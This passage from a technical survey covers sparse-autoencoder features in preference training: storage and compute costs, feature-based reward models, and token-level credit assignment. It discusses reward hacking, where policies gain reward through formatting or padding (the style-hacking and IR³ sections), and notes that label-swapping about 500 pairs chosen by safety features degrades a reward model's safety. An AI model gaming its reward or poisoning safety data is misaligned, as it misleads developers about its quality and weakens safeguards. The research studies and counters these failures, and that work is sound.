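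### Storing the reference model's results

UltraFeedback, the dataset in FPO's experiments, has roughly 61,000 preference pairs, or 122,000 responses. If each response has 500 tokens, there are 61 million token positions. The table below shows how much space different reference results would take, assuming 2 bytes per value or feature index and 4 bytes per token index.

| Stored result | Total size | What the training program can compute from it |
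|---|---|---|
| One margin per pair | 0.1 MB | DPO's loss |
| 50 pooled features per response | 24 MB | FPO's constraint, with some reference values missing |
| Log-probability of every written token | 122 MB | DPO's loss and per-token log-ratios |
| Whole pooled feature code per response, including zeros | 4 GB | FPO's constraint, with no missing values |
| 50 features at every position | 12 GB | A feature constraint without pooling |
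| 100 most likely tokens at every position | 37 GB | A close approximation of TDPO's constraint |
| Last activation at every position | 281 GB | TDPO's constraint, up to rounding |
| Full distribution at every position | 31 TB | TDPO's constraint |

FPO's list is more than a million times smaller than the full distributions. Sparsity reduces the size by a factor of 2,560, and pooling over 500 positions by another factor of 500. Yin and colleagues give TDPO's storage as proportional to $2NV$, for $N$ pairs and a vocabulary of size $V$. This formula omits the number of tokens per response and gives only 62 GB here, so it understates FPO's advantage over storing the full distributions.

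Other options fall between 24 MB and 31 TB of storage. Saving the whole pooled code would take 4 GB and give FPO the reference values it is missing. A list of the most likely tokens at every position would fit on a laptop.

### Counting the arithmetic

When a model multiplies an activation by a matrix, it uses each entry of the matrix once, in one multiplication and one addition. The number of these multiply-adds per token is therefore about the same as the number of parameters involved:

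| Step in Gemma 2 2B | Multiply-adds per token |
|---|---|
| SAE encoder, 2,304 × 16,384 | 38 million |
| Output layer, 2,304 × 256,000 | 590 million |
| All the other layers | 2,025 million |
| Whole forward pass | 2,615 million |

Attention between positions adds somewhat more, depending on the length of the text. The SAE encoder adds only 1.4% to the computation in a forward pass, and FPO doesn't need the decoder.

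FPO still computes all the logits, at 590 million multiply-adds per token for each model, because the preference term uses the policy's logits and the margin uses the reference model's. Once both sets of logits exist, the KL divergence takes only a few operations per vocabulary entry, or around a million per token. Encoding the policy's activation takes far more arithmetic, at 38 million multiply-adds.

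Computing the reference model's results before training reduces the computation in each training step. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so training the policy takes the equivalent of three forward passes, and running the reference model adds a fourth. Precomputing removes that fourth pass from each step, but the reference model and the SAE still have to run over the data once beforehand. Yin and colleagues trained for one epoch, so the reference model would process each response once whether or not its results were precomputed. Total computation falls only if developers reuse the stored results for several epochs or several training runs.

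### The measured saving

Yin and colleagues measured average GPU memory use on a single H100 over the first 1,000 training steps. FPO used about 17% less memory than TDPO-2 and nearly the same amount as SimPO, which has neither a reference model nor an SAE. They describe this in their introduction as a 17.6% reduction in computational cost, but the figure refers to memory, and they give no training times. Memory use can also briefly rise well above the average, and its peak determines whether a run fits on a GPU.

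FPO saves only 17% of memory, even though its code is thousands of times more compact, because most of the memory goes to things that FPO doesn't change. A common setup with the Adam optimizer keeps about 16 bytes per parameter for the policy's weights, gradients and running averages, which comes to 42 GB for Gemma 2 2B. The policy's activations and its own table of logits take up additional memory.

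Part of the 17% memory saving also doesn't come from using features. TDPO-2 kept the reference model in memory, where its weights take 5.2 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. If FPO used 50 GB, for example, TDPO-2 would have used about 60 GB, and the reference model's weights would account for about half the difference. Any method that computes the reference model's outputs before training, including ordinary DPO, can save the same 5.2 GB.

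### The price of an SAE

FPO could use a published SAE from Gemma Scope, so the experiment did not include the computation needed to train one. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained each SAE with about 16,000 features on 4 billion tokens. For the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, generating the activations takes about $8 \times 10^{18}$ multiply-adds, and training the SAE takes about $10^{18}$ more. FPO's preference training on 61 million tokens takes about $5 \times 10^{17}$. Generating activations and training an SAE on this scale for a single FPO run would therefore take nearly 20 times as much computation as the run itself.

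Smaller budgets are possible, and recent projects differ widely:

| Project | Language model | SAE training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 8 GPU-hours |
| Jing and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 116 GPU-hours |
| Jing and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 352 GPU-hours |

Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Teach the Way It Thinks*, used SAE features to select and order problems for reinforcement learning. They trained both of their SAEs on the same 80 GB of text, using A100 GPUs. Zhao and colleagues used a newer type of GPU and an SAE half as wide relative to the activation, so the two groups' training hours are not directly comparable. Using a trained SAE takes little computation. Jing and colleagues encoded all 103,022 training problems in about one GPU-hour. They note that the public SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* appeared after they had started, so later projects on those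 models may not need to train their own.

### Storing the likely tokens instead

The most direct competitor to FPO comes from knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" model to reproduce the output distribution of a larger "teacher". The standard loss is the KL divergence from teacher to student. If the reference model is the teacher and the policy is the student, this is the quantity TDPO computes at each position.

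Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, stored only the teacher's 100 most likely tokens at each position. Let $S$ be the set of stored tokens, $M$ their total probability under the reference model and $z$ the policy's logits. The KL divergence restricted to $S$ is then

$$\sum_{v \in S} p_{\text{ref}}(v) \log p_{\text{ref}}(v) \;-\; \sum_{v \in S} p_{\text{ref}}(v)\, z_v \;+\; M \log \sum_{v'} e^{z_{v'}}$$

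The first sum is a constant, and the second uses only 100 of the policy's logits. The last term contains the logarithm of the softmax denominator, a single number that the preference loss already uses. The constraint therefore requires no additional matrix multiplication and no SAE.

In one experiment, a student model with 3.2 billion parameters learned from a teacher with 8 billion, on one H200 GPU with sequences of 8,192 tokens. The training loss was almost the same as with the teacher's full distributions. Peak memory fell from 103 to 78 GB and the time per step from 25.9 to 18.5 seconds, mostly because the teacher no longer had to run.

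So few tokens are enough because next-token distributions are nearly sparse. Wijmans, Huval and colleagues (2024) found in *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* that the average probability falls below about 1 in 4,000 by the 50th most likely token. In the models they tested, fewer than 0.02% of the probabilities were large enough to affect the gradient at ordinary precision. For a vocabulary of 256,000, that is about 50 tokens, roughly the number of features active in an SAE code.

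Cutting off the list introduces a bias. Suppose the stored tokens have 98% of the reference model's probability. The formula above is smallest when the policy gives these tokens 100%, so it would push even a policy identical to the reference model towards less varied text. Preserving variety is one of the main purposes of TDPO's constraint. A simple correction would be to store the remaining 2% as one extra entry and compare it with the policy's remaining probability.

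*Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) avoids the bias differently, by storing tokens drawn at random from the teacher's distribution instead of the most likely ones. Unlikely tokens appear in proportion to their probability, so the estimate is correct on average. *Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation* (2026) gives a storage size of 3 bytes per sampled token for a vocabulary of 100,000. With 64 tokens per position, the 61 million positions in our example would take about 12 GB, or slightly more with Gemma's larger vocabulary.

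### Storing activations, or written tokens only

Developers could also store the reference model's last activation, which has 2,304 numbers per token instead of the 256,000 in the full distribution. Applying the final normalisation and multiplying by the reference model's output matrix recovers the distribution with no truncation. This method takes 281 GB of disk space, 1.2 GB of GPU memory for the matrix and 590 million multiply-adds per token, but it avoids the other three quarters of the reference model's forward pass. Lieberum and colleagues stored much more, about 20 pebibytes of activations. They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once.

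Comparing the stored activations directly, without the output matrix, would take even less computation, but the evidence from distillation is discouraging. When Ryskulov and colleagues trained a student only to match the teacher's internal activations, its benchmark scores collapsed. Combining this loss with the KL divergence worked best. The same collapse might not occur in preference training, because FPO's policy starts as an exact copy of the reference model, while their student started out damaged by compression.

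The cheapest option is to store the log-probabilities of the written tokens, 122 MB for the whole dataset. These are enough for DPO, but they don't give the KL divergence, which is an average over tokens drawn from one of the two models. *SpikeOPD* (2026) states the relation for tokens drawn from the policy:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(v) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\big]$$

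Suppose the policy gives "yes" a probability of 80% and "no" 20%, and the reference model gives each 50%. The log-ratio is 0.47 for "yes" and $-0.92$ for "no". Averaging these over the policy's choices gives the correct KL divergence, $0.8 \times 0.47 - 0.2 \times 0.92 = 0.19$. If a dataset always contains "no" at this point, the average is $-0.92$, but a KL divergence is never negative. Preference datasets usually contain text by other models or by people, so the average of their log-ratios is not a reliable estimate of the KL divergence.

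### Computing the loss in pieces

These methods all reduce the reference model's contribution to memory use, but none shrinks the policy's own table of logits, which can take up the most memory when training small models. Wijmans and colleagues estimate that this table takes up 89% of Gemma 2 2B's training memory when 16 GPUs share the model's weights and optimizer data.

Cut Cross-Entropy never holds the whole table of logits in the GPU's main memory. The log-probability of a token in the text is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. The program computes the logits in small blocks in the GPU's fast on-chip memory, adds their exponentials to a running total for the denominator and discards each block. During the backward pass, it recomputes the blocks and skips the rest of the gradient calculation for those whose probabilities are all negligible.

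They compared it with other implementations on 8,192 tokens, with the dimensions of Gemma 2 2B:

| Implementation | Peak memory for loss and gradient | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch | 28,000 MB | 208 ms |
| PyTorch with its compiler | 16,000 MB | 143 ms |
| Torch Tune, 8 chunks | 9,631 MB | 169 ms |
| Liger Kernels | 1,474 MB | 304 ms |
| Cut Cross-Entropy | 1,164 MB | 145 ms |

Nearly all of the remaining 1,164 MB holds the gradients, which any method has to store. This method uses about 27 GB less memory than a standard implementation and is almost as fast as the fastest alternative. It works for any loss based on the probabilities of written tokens, including DPO, SimPO and the preference term in FPO.

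Ryskulov and colleagues extended the idea to the KL divergence with a stored top-100 list. At 8,192 tokens, peak memory fell further, from 78 to 58 GB. At 32,768 tokens it was about 128 GB, compared with an estimated 250 GB for the ordinary calculation, which would not have fit on their GPU. The method requires an additional multiplication by the output matrix during the backward pass. A simpler variant that kept the policy's logits was faster at 8,192 tokens but used 62 GB.

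TDPO could use the same technique with few changes. Its constraint is a sum of KL divergences over positions, so a program can process a few positions at a time and add up the results. If the reference model stays loaded, the program can compute both models' logits in blocks without truncating or storing the distributions.

Yin and colleagues compared FPO with a version of TDPO that used neither a stored list nor blocks. No published experiment tests FPO against these alternatives in preference training. But TDPO with a stored top-100 list and a block-by-block loss should use less memory than FPO as published, because it also removes the policy's table. It also constrains the output distribution directly. FPO would still need less disk space, 24 MB compared with 37 GB, but disk space is rarely the scarce resource. FPO can also calculate its preference term block by block, and then the two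 methods would need similar amounts of memory.

### Fresh responses cannot be precomputed

In reinforcement learning, a feature constraint would need a new reference pass for every rollout, as GRPO's KL penalty does, because a stored result for one response can't be reused for a response with different wording. If the SAE is at the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, the constraint could skip the reference model's output layer. That would save about a fifth of the reference pass's computation, after accounting for what the encoder adds, but it wouldn't reduce the policy's computation.

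The KL penalty also adds less overhead here, because the program can estimate it from one log-ratio per generated token. Each estimate is noisy, but training averages over many thousands of tokens.

Zhao and colleagues timed each part of GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B. Their method keeps the KL penalty, so the features come as an addition:

| Part of a training step | GRPO | GRPO with SAE features |
|---|---|---|
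| Generating rollouts | 33.1 s | 37.8 s |
| Grading answers | 3.5 s | 2.7 s |
| Log-probabilities under the earlier policy and the reference model | 12.3 s | 13.6 s |
| Updating the policy | 32.4 s | 36.6 s |
| Extracting and comparing features | – | 1.1 s |
| Whole step | 81.4 s | 92.0 s |

The features themselves add 1.4% to the time of a step and raise peak memory from 17.3 to 18.4 GB. The whole step takes 13% longer, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to longer responses from the policy trained with features. Computing log-probabilities, including those for the KL penalty, takes 15% of an ordinary step, while generating rollouts and updating the policy take 80%. Even a replacement for the KL penalty that took no time would therefore save little in this setting. Features could save more by replacing a large judge model.

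## Can a reward model be built on sparse features?

An ordinary reward model takes a lot of compute to train and run. Training adjusts a model with billions of parameters, often on tens of thousands of labelled pairs, and the trained model outputs a single number with no explanation.

If an SAE's features already represent the properties people care about, a reward model could use them as inputs instead of learning those properties from scratch. It would need few trained parameters and few labelled pairs, and its score would split into contributions from named features. Two methods from the AI conference AAAI 2026 each achieve part of this. SARM's score splits into feature contributions, but the method still trains half a language model on a full-sized dataset. SparseRM trains only a tiny network on 1,000 pairs, but its score doesn't split into feature contributions.

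### A score with three entries

The simplest feature-based reward multiplies each feature's value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, f_i(x,y)$$

For example, a reward model might assign a weight of 0.5 to a feature for worked calculations, 0.3 to one for headings and bullet points, and $-0.8$ to one for harmful instructions.

| Response | Calculation | Formatting | Harm | Score | Score with a formatting weight of 0.1 |
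|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and careful | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Polished but thin | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Neat but harmful | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.8 | −1.0 |

The polished answer scores 0.4 points higher than the careful one because formatting contributes 0.9 of its 1.4 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that lead means a 60% chance that a person prefers the polished answer. A developer who disagrees can lower the formatting weight to 0.1 without retraining. The careful answer's score stays the same because its formatting feature is off, so it now leads by 0.2, which means a 55% chance that a person prefers it.

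### SARM puts the features inside the reward model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build SARM in two stages. First, they train a TopK SAE on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model. They use only the last token of each sentence because they want features that describe whole passages rather than single words. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the SAE has 65,536 features, of which 192 are active at a time.

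SARM's second stage discards every layer above the SAE, along with the SAE's decoder, and attaches a linear head with one weight per feature. It then trains the head and all the language model layers below the SAE on about 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, keeping the encoder frozen. To score a response, SARM encodes the activation at the response's last token and adds up at most 192 weighted features. This gives one score for the whole response, with no separate credit for individual tokens.

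The breakdown is exact because the head reads the code directly. Attaching an SAE to a finished reward model gives only an approximation. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for analysing reward models, writes the ordinary reward as $r = w_r^\top h + b_r$ and replaces the activation $h$ with its reconstruction:

$$r \approx r_0 + \sum_i u_i f_i, \qquad u_i = d_i^\top w_r$$

The constant $r_0$ combines the offsets, and each feature's weight $u_i$ is the dot product of its direction $d_i$ and the reward direction $w_r$. The formula leaves out $w_r^\top e$, the part of the reward that comes from the reconstruction error $e$. SARM has no such term because anything the encoder misses cannot affect the score.

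After training, Zhang and colleagues collected passages that activate each feature and had OpenAI's GPT-4o describe the feature from those passages. For example, a feature for calculations and programming has a weight of $+0.00080$, and one for harmful advice has a weight of $-0.00088$. Labelling the features after training matters because training changes the layers below the SAE, so a feature may no longer respond to the same text.

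To test whether the scores could be adjusted, they multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe responses by a constant. Scores for the preferred responses to safety questions rose, and the distribution of all other scores barely changed. They show this only in plots, without reporting the size of the shift or whether the reward model ranked more pairs correctly afterwards. They also did not train a policy against SARM, so the experiment shows that the scores can be controlled, but not that a model trained on them can be.

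### SARM against ordinary reward models

Zhang and colleagues tested SARM on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives good responses higher scores than bad ones. Its "Ties" category contains questions with several equally good answers.

| Model | Parameters | Overall | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
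| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.5 billion | 71.8 | 69.7 | 40.6 | 60.1 | 94.2 | 94.1 | 71.7 |
| Tulu-3-70B | 70 billion | 72.2 | 80.8 | 36.9 | 67.8 | 86.9 | 77.8 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | – | 72.3 | 82.9 | 39.7 | 65.2 | 87.3 | 73.4 | 85.4 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 27 billion | 72.5 | 75.6 | 35.0 | 64.5 | 92.2 | 91.3 | 76.3 |
| SARM-2B | 2.0 billion | 62.5 | 55.6 | 35.6 | 60.7 | 84.9 | 82.4 | 56.0 |
| SARM-4B | 4.3 billion | 73.6 | 68.5 | 42.5 | 63.9 | 91.3 | 96.0 | 79.6 |

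SARM-4B had the highest overall score in this 2025 comparison. The most informative comparison is with the Skywork model, which is also a Llama with 8 billion parameters and comes from the team that compiled SARM's preference pairs. SARM leads it by 1.8 points, mostly because of the Ties category. Without Ties, the average lead is 0.7 points, and SARM is behind on factuality and safety. The itemised score therefore loses little or no accuracy here, and each judgement takes roughly half the computation because SARM omits the upper half of the language model.

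It is less clear that the features caused the improvement. The overall score fell from 73.6 to 68.4 when Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, and to 71.5 when they used an SAE trained on all tokens instead of sentence endings. The trained encoder therefore scored higher than a random one, but Zhang and colleagues did not test the same half-depth Llama with an ordinary scalar head on its activation.

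Experiments with the smaller Llama suggest that the overall score depends mostly on the language model. Moving the SAE from layer 7 to layer 14 raised the score from 36.2 to 62.5, since more layers could then learn the task. Changing the SAE's width from 8 to 32 times the length of the activation moved the score by less than 1.5 points, and changing the number of active features from 48 to 240 moved it by less than one point.

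### SparseRM trains only a small head

SARM still trains several billion parameters. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and uses SAEs that Google and others had already published. Its method has three steps.

The first step is to select features by running the chosen and rejected responses through the language model and the SAE, then counting how often each feature is active at the last token. A feature that is active on 60% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones has a separation score of 0.4. The selected set contains the 128 features that lean most towards chosen responses and the 128 that lean most towards rejected ones.

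Next they measure how far the activation extends in each of the 256 decoder directions:

$$p_i = h^\top d_i$$

Unlike the feature's value in the code, this projection is computed without a threshold, so it is rarely zero and can be negative. SparseRM therefore uses the SAE as a source of directions, and the input to its reward head is not sparse.

Finally, a small network with 512 hidden units turns the 256 projections into a score $s$. Training minimises a margin loss, which is zero once the chosen response leads by at least $\gamma$:

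$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\ \gamma - (s_w - s_l)\big)$$

With the usual offsets, such a network has $256 \times 512 + 512 + 512 + 1 = 132{,}097$ parameters. Liu and colleagues say it trains less than 1% as many parameters as the competing reward models, even though those use LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole model. But the hidden layer mixes the projections, so a developer can no longer see each feature's contribution or adjust it by changing one weight.

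They trained a separate reward model for each of three tasks, with about 1,000 pairs per task: truthfulness (TruthfulQA), general safety (SafeRLHF) and resistance to hostile prompts (Red-Teaming). On held-out pairs, with Gemma 2 9B as the language model, accuracy depended surprisingly little on the choice of input:

| Input to the head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature values from the SAE's code | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
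| Projections onto random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Projections onto the chosen directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |

Choosing the 256 directions improves accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.9 points over using random ones, so most of the accuracy must come from information in the activation that almost any 256 projections would preserve. A head that takes the whole dense activation as input does equally well on these pairs.

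The tasks are also narrow, and each concerns a property that the language model represents clearly. General preferences are harder to read from an activation. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, a linear probe trained on 800 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback distinguished chosen from rejected responses with at most 55% accuracy. That experiment used the smaller Gemma 2 2B and judged each response on its own, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that 1,000 pairs may not be enough for a general reward model.

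### SparseRM in a DPO loop

Liu and colleagues then used SparseRM to improve a policy over five rounds. In each round, they prompted the policy to write a correct and an incorrect answer to every question. They scored both answers with SparseRM and discarded the pair if the answer meant to be correct scored lower. They then trained the policy on the remaining pairs with DPO. SparseRM only filtered the pairs, so the size of its scores did not affect the policy's updates.

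The results below for the two safety tasks are the share of 1,000 held-out pairs in which the final policy gives the better response a higher probability. The TruthfulQA results are the share of multiple-choice questions in which the final policy gives the correct answer the highest probability.

| Filter | 2B: SafeRLHF | 2B: Red-Teaming | 2B: TruthfulQA | 9B: SafeRLHF | 9B: Red-Teaming | 9B: TruthfulQA |
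|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4 | 61.8 | 56.1 | 78.1 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| Standard reward model | 77.9 | 65.2 | 56.7 | 78.7 | 59.3 | 62.5 |
| Generalizable RM | 79.4 | 67.8 | 59.3 | 78.9 | 61.2 | 64.2 |
| GRAM | 79.0 | 65.8 | 60.0 | 79.3 | 60.7 | 64.7 |
| SparseRM | 79.5 | 67.0 | 59.3 | 79.9 | 60.4 | 65.2 |

Filtering with SparseRM gains 3 to 6 points over no filter with the 2B model and 1.5 to 3.2 points with the 9B model. The standard error of a result near 80% on 1,000 pairs is about 1.3 points, so the differences between SparseRM and its two strongest rivals are too small to rank them. Matching much larger reward models with 132,000 trained parameters is still a good result. But these tests measure probabilities for existing text, and Liu and colleagues do not report whether the policies wrote safer answers.

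The saving is mainly in training. To score a response, SparseRM must still run the language model up to the layer it uses, which is about halfway through the 2B model and three quarters of the way through the 9B model.

### Safety features in an ordinary reward model

Features can also help developers examine a reward model that was not designed around them. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained two ordinary reward models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, and then trained an SAE on each model's activations. For every feature, they compared its total activity $h_i^+$ on chosen responses with its total $h_i^-$ on rejected ones:

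$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant $C$ keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated how relevant the features with the largest differences were to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 that got the top rating. They scored each preference pair by how much more active these features are in the chosen response than in the rejected one, counting features with a negative $s_i$ against the chosen response.

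To see whether these scores identify the pairs that teach a reward model about safety, they swapped the chosen and rejected labels of the top-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. They compared this with swapping random pairs and with swapping the pairs on which the original reward model's scores differed most. The table gives accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2:

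| Swapped pairs | Selected by | 1B: safety | 1B: chat | 3B: safety | 3B: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 0.5% | Chance | 93.2 | 91.9 | 94.7 | 90.2 |
| 0.5% | Reward difference | 89.9 | 88.8 | 93.2 | 86.6 |
| 0.5% | Safety features | 83.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| 5% | Chance | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 5% | Reward difference | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
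| 5% | Safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Swapping about 500 pairs lowered safety accuracy by 8 to 9 points and left chat accuracy intact. The features therefore locate the data that matters for safety, which could help an attacker as much as a developer. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores had a smaller effect, raising safety accuracy by 1.9 points in the smaller model and 1.6 in the larger one (14 and 12 of the 740 test pairs).

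### How much of the preference signal is style?

*The Anatomy of Alignment* examines what a preference loss rewards. Its method, Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), freezes a Gemma 2 model and trains an adapter to change the SAE features at layer 12. Despite the name, the training uses SimPO's loss on stored pairs. For an activation $h$, the adapter computes one adjustment per feature:

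$$v = \text{sign}(a)\,\max(|a| - \tau,\ 0), \qquad a = W_a h + b_a$$

The threshold $\tau$ sets small adjustments to zero, and a penalty on $v$ keeps the number of adjusted features low, at 95 per token in the 2B model and 58 in the 9B model. The program adds $v$ to the feature code, sets any negative values to zero, decodes the result and adds back the original reconstruction error. Since everything else is frozen, the adjustments show which features the training used.

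A language model sorted the features by their descriptions. "Style" covers punctuation, lists, capitalisation and similar matters, and "alignment" covers concepts such as honesty, ethics and refusal. The researchers then switched off the adapter's changes to one group at a time and measured the loss. The percentages below show how much of the adapter's total improvement each change undoes:

| Condition | 2B: loss | 2B: improvement lost | 9B: loss | 9B: improvement lost |
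|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 100% | 6.09 | 100% |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 0% | 2.46 | 0% |
| Alignment features off | 2.63 | 1% | 2.67 | 6% |
| Style features off | 5.12 | 58% | 3.21 | 21% |
| Both off | 5.45 | 65% | 4.10 | 45% |
| New adapter trained without style features | 3.90 | 30% | 2.62 | 4% |

Style matters more than alignment in both models. The researchers put the per-feature ratio at 37 to 1 in the 2B model and about 5 to 1 in the 9B model. Even if every misclassified feature had no effect, the ratios would still be 22 to 1 and 3 to 1. The researchers call this style-hacking because the adapter lowers the loss more through presentation than through substance.

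The last row of the table weakens that conclusion for the larger model. An adapter that had no access to style features from the start achieved 96% of the improvement, so the 9B adapter used style features but hardly needed them. The "style" category is also very broad in the 2B model, where it accounts for about half of all feature activity on ordinary benchmark questions, so switching it off removes much of what the adapter can work with.

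The adapter's output also became nearly unreadable, with missing spaces and stray symbols. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate fell from 8.5% to 1.0% for the 2B model and from 34.7% to 0.2% for the 9B model. Training without style features raised these rates only to 2.9% and 5.6%. FSRL therefore shows what SimPO's loss can reward when nothing else constrains the model. It doesn't show that people prefer style to honesty, or that full fine-tuning changes the model in the same way. The preference labels came from another reward model, ArmoRM, and may reflect its bias toward formatting.

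### A readable score can still mislead

A feature's label describes the text on which the feature is active, which may differ from what the feature rewards. In SARM, the feature labelled "ethical considerations" has a positive weight, but one of its listed examples is a stock closing line that invites further questions. Raising this weight to promote ethical answers would also reward such closing lines. Shi and colleagues list one feature as negative because it is more active on rejected responses, although its description is about avoiding harm and promoting respect. One of those responses is a needless refusal to give video game tips, so the feature may partly track excessive caution.

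Labels can also hide a simpler explanation for what features detect. Nagilla (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an SAE on responses filtered by reward and found features that separated good reasoning from bad. Much of the difference was whether the solution was finished. Of the good responses, 99% had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. Length, a closed reasoning section and a boxed answer were enough to rank a good response above a bad one 70% of the time.

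Correlated features cause a different problem, because they can share credit arbitrarily. Suppose careful calculation and neat formatting always occur together and at equal strength in the training pairs. Then only the sum of their weights affects the loss, and training can't tell which of the two people were rewarding:

| Weight on calculation | Weight on formatting | Score with both at strength 2 | Score with formatting alone at strength 3 |
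|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

All three reward models fit the data equally well, but they would give very different scores to a policy that learns to produce formatting without calculation. Features overlap in this way in SARM's own examples, where a sentence praising reusable code activates both the feature for calculations and programming and the one for general advice. Both have positive weights, so lowering one weight would leave the other feature's reward in place. Feature absorption can leave similar gaps.

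A component can also contribute a lot to the score but have little causal effect on it. Nadaf split the scores of two ordinary reward models into contributions from their layers' components, then swapped each component's activations between a good and a bad response to see how much the score changed. For one pair, the last layer's MLP contributed 5.6 points, more than any other component, but swapping it had almost no effect. Swapping the first layer's MLP changed the score by 30 points. On average, the ranking by contribution did not predict the ranking by effect in either model. The test covered only three pairs per model and did not involve SAE features. In SARM, changing a feature's weight changes the score by exactly the calculated amount, but finding which part of a response activated the feature requires tracing the activation through all the layers below.

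Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, avoid relying on labels by selecting features through known failures. They first train a new reward network to tell an aligned model's responses from those of its predecessor, then train an SAE on that network's last activation $h$ with an extra term for errors that change the reward:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\big(w_r^\top h - w_r^\top \hat{h}\big)^2$$

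Next they take a small set of responses that earned high rewards through a known trick, such as padding. They flag each feature whose average contribution on these responses is positive and at least two standard deviations above normal. They then remove the flagged contributions from the reward and train the model further on this cleaner version. Other variants subtract the flagged part as a penalty or cap it.

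Beigi and colleagues report that these features identify hacked responses with more than 90% precision, and that the corrected models hack less while keeping their capabilities within 3% of the original. This goes further than SARM's experiment because a policy learns from the adjusted reward. But the method needs examples of a hack, so it cannot flag one that nobody has noticed. If a feature that is unusually active on padded answers also contributes to good long ones, removing it also takes away deserved reward.

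## Can features reward or penalise particular tokens and behaviours?

SARM and SparseRM score a response as a whole, as does a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem. GRPO then gives every token in the response the same advantage. If a 400-token solution contains a single wrong multiplication, training makes all 400 tokens less likely, including the correct ones. It also reinforces any unnecessary steps in a correct solution. Determining which tokens contributed to the result is the problem of credit assignment.

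A process reward model scores each step of a solution separately, but developers have to train it on labels for individual steps or on many additional rollouts. SAE features provide detailed feedback with less extra work, because the policy already computes the activations that the SAE takes as input.

### SAEPO takes credit from the other rollouts

SAEPO, the method of Zhao and colleagues, gives a token more credit when similar tokens appear in correct rollouts and less when they appear in wrong ones. For each question, training goes through five steps:

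1. The policy writes eight rollouts. A program checks the final answers and splits the rollouts into a correct and a wrong set.
2. A frozen SAE encodes the activation at every token. The SAE for Qwen3-1.7B reads layer 21 and has 65,536 features, of which eight are active on an average token.
3. For a given token, the program computes the cosine similarity $c_u$ between its code and the code of every token $u$ in another rollout $h$. It then takes a weighted average that favours the closest matches:

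$$m_h = \sum_u w_u\, c_u, \qquad w_u = \frac{e^{c_u/\tau}}{\sum_{u'} e^{c_{u'}/\tau}}$$

4. It averages $m_h$ over the other correct rollouts to get $s^+$ and over the other wrong rollouts to get $s^-$. With $n^+$ correct and $n^-$ wrong rollouts in the group, the token's score is

$$S = \rho\,(s^+ - s^-), \qquad \rho = \frac{2\min(n^+, n^-)}{n^+ + n^-}$$

5. It standardises the scores over the whole training batch, using their mean $\mu_S$ and standard deviation $\sigma_S$, and adds the result to the ordinary advantage:

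$$A_t = A^{\text{out}} + \alpha\,\frac{S_t - \mu_S}{\sigma_S}$$

Zhao and colleagues set $\tau = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 2$. At this $\tau$, a match with similarity 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one with similarity 0.7, so $m_h$ is close to the similarity of the best match. The position of the match doesn't matter, so the program can pair the same step in two rollouts even when one reaches it much later. The factor $\rho$ is 1 when half the rollouts are correct and 0.25 when only one in eight is.

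Suppose the policy writes four rollouts for a question about the area of a rectangle 8 wide and 3 high. Rollouts A and B answer 24, while C and D answer 25. Assume the batch has a mean score of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The ordinary advantage is $+1$ for A and B and $-1$ for C and D.

| Token | $s^+$ | $s^-$ | $S$ | Standardised | Final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "24" in A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | $1 + 2 = 3$ |
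| "so" in A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 | $1 - 1 = 0$ |
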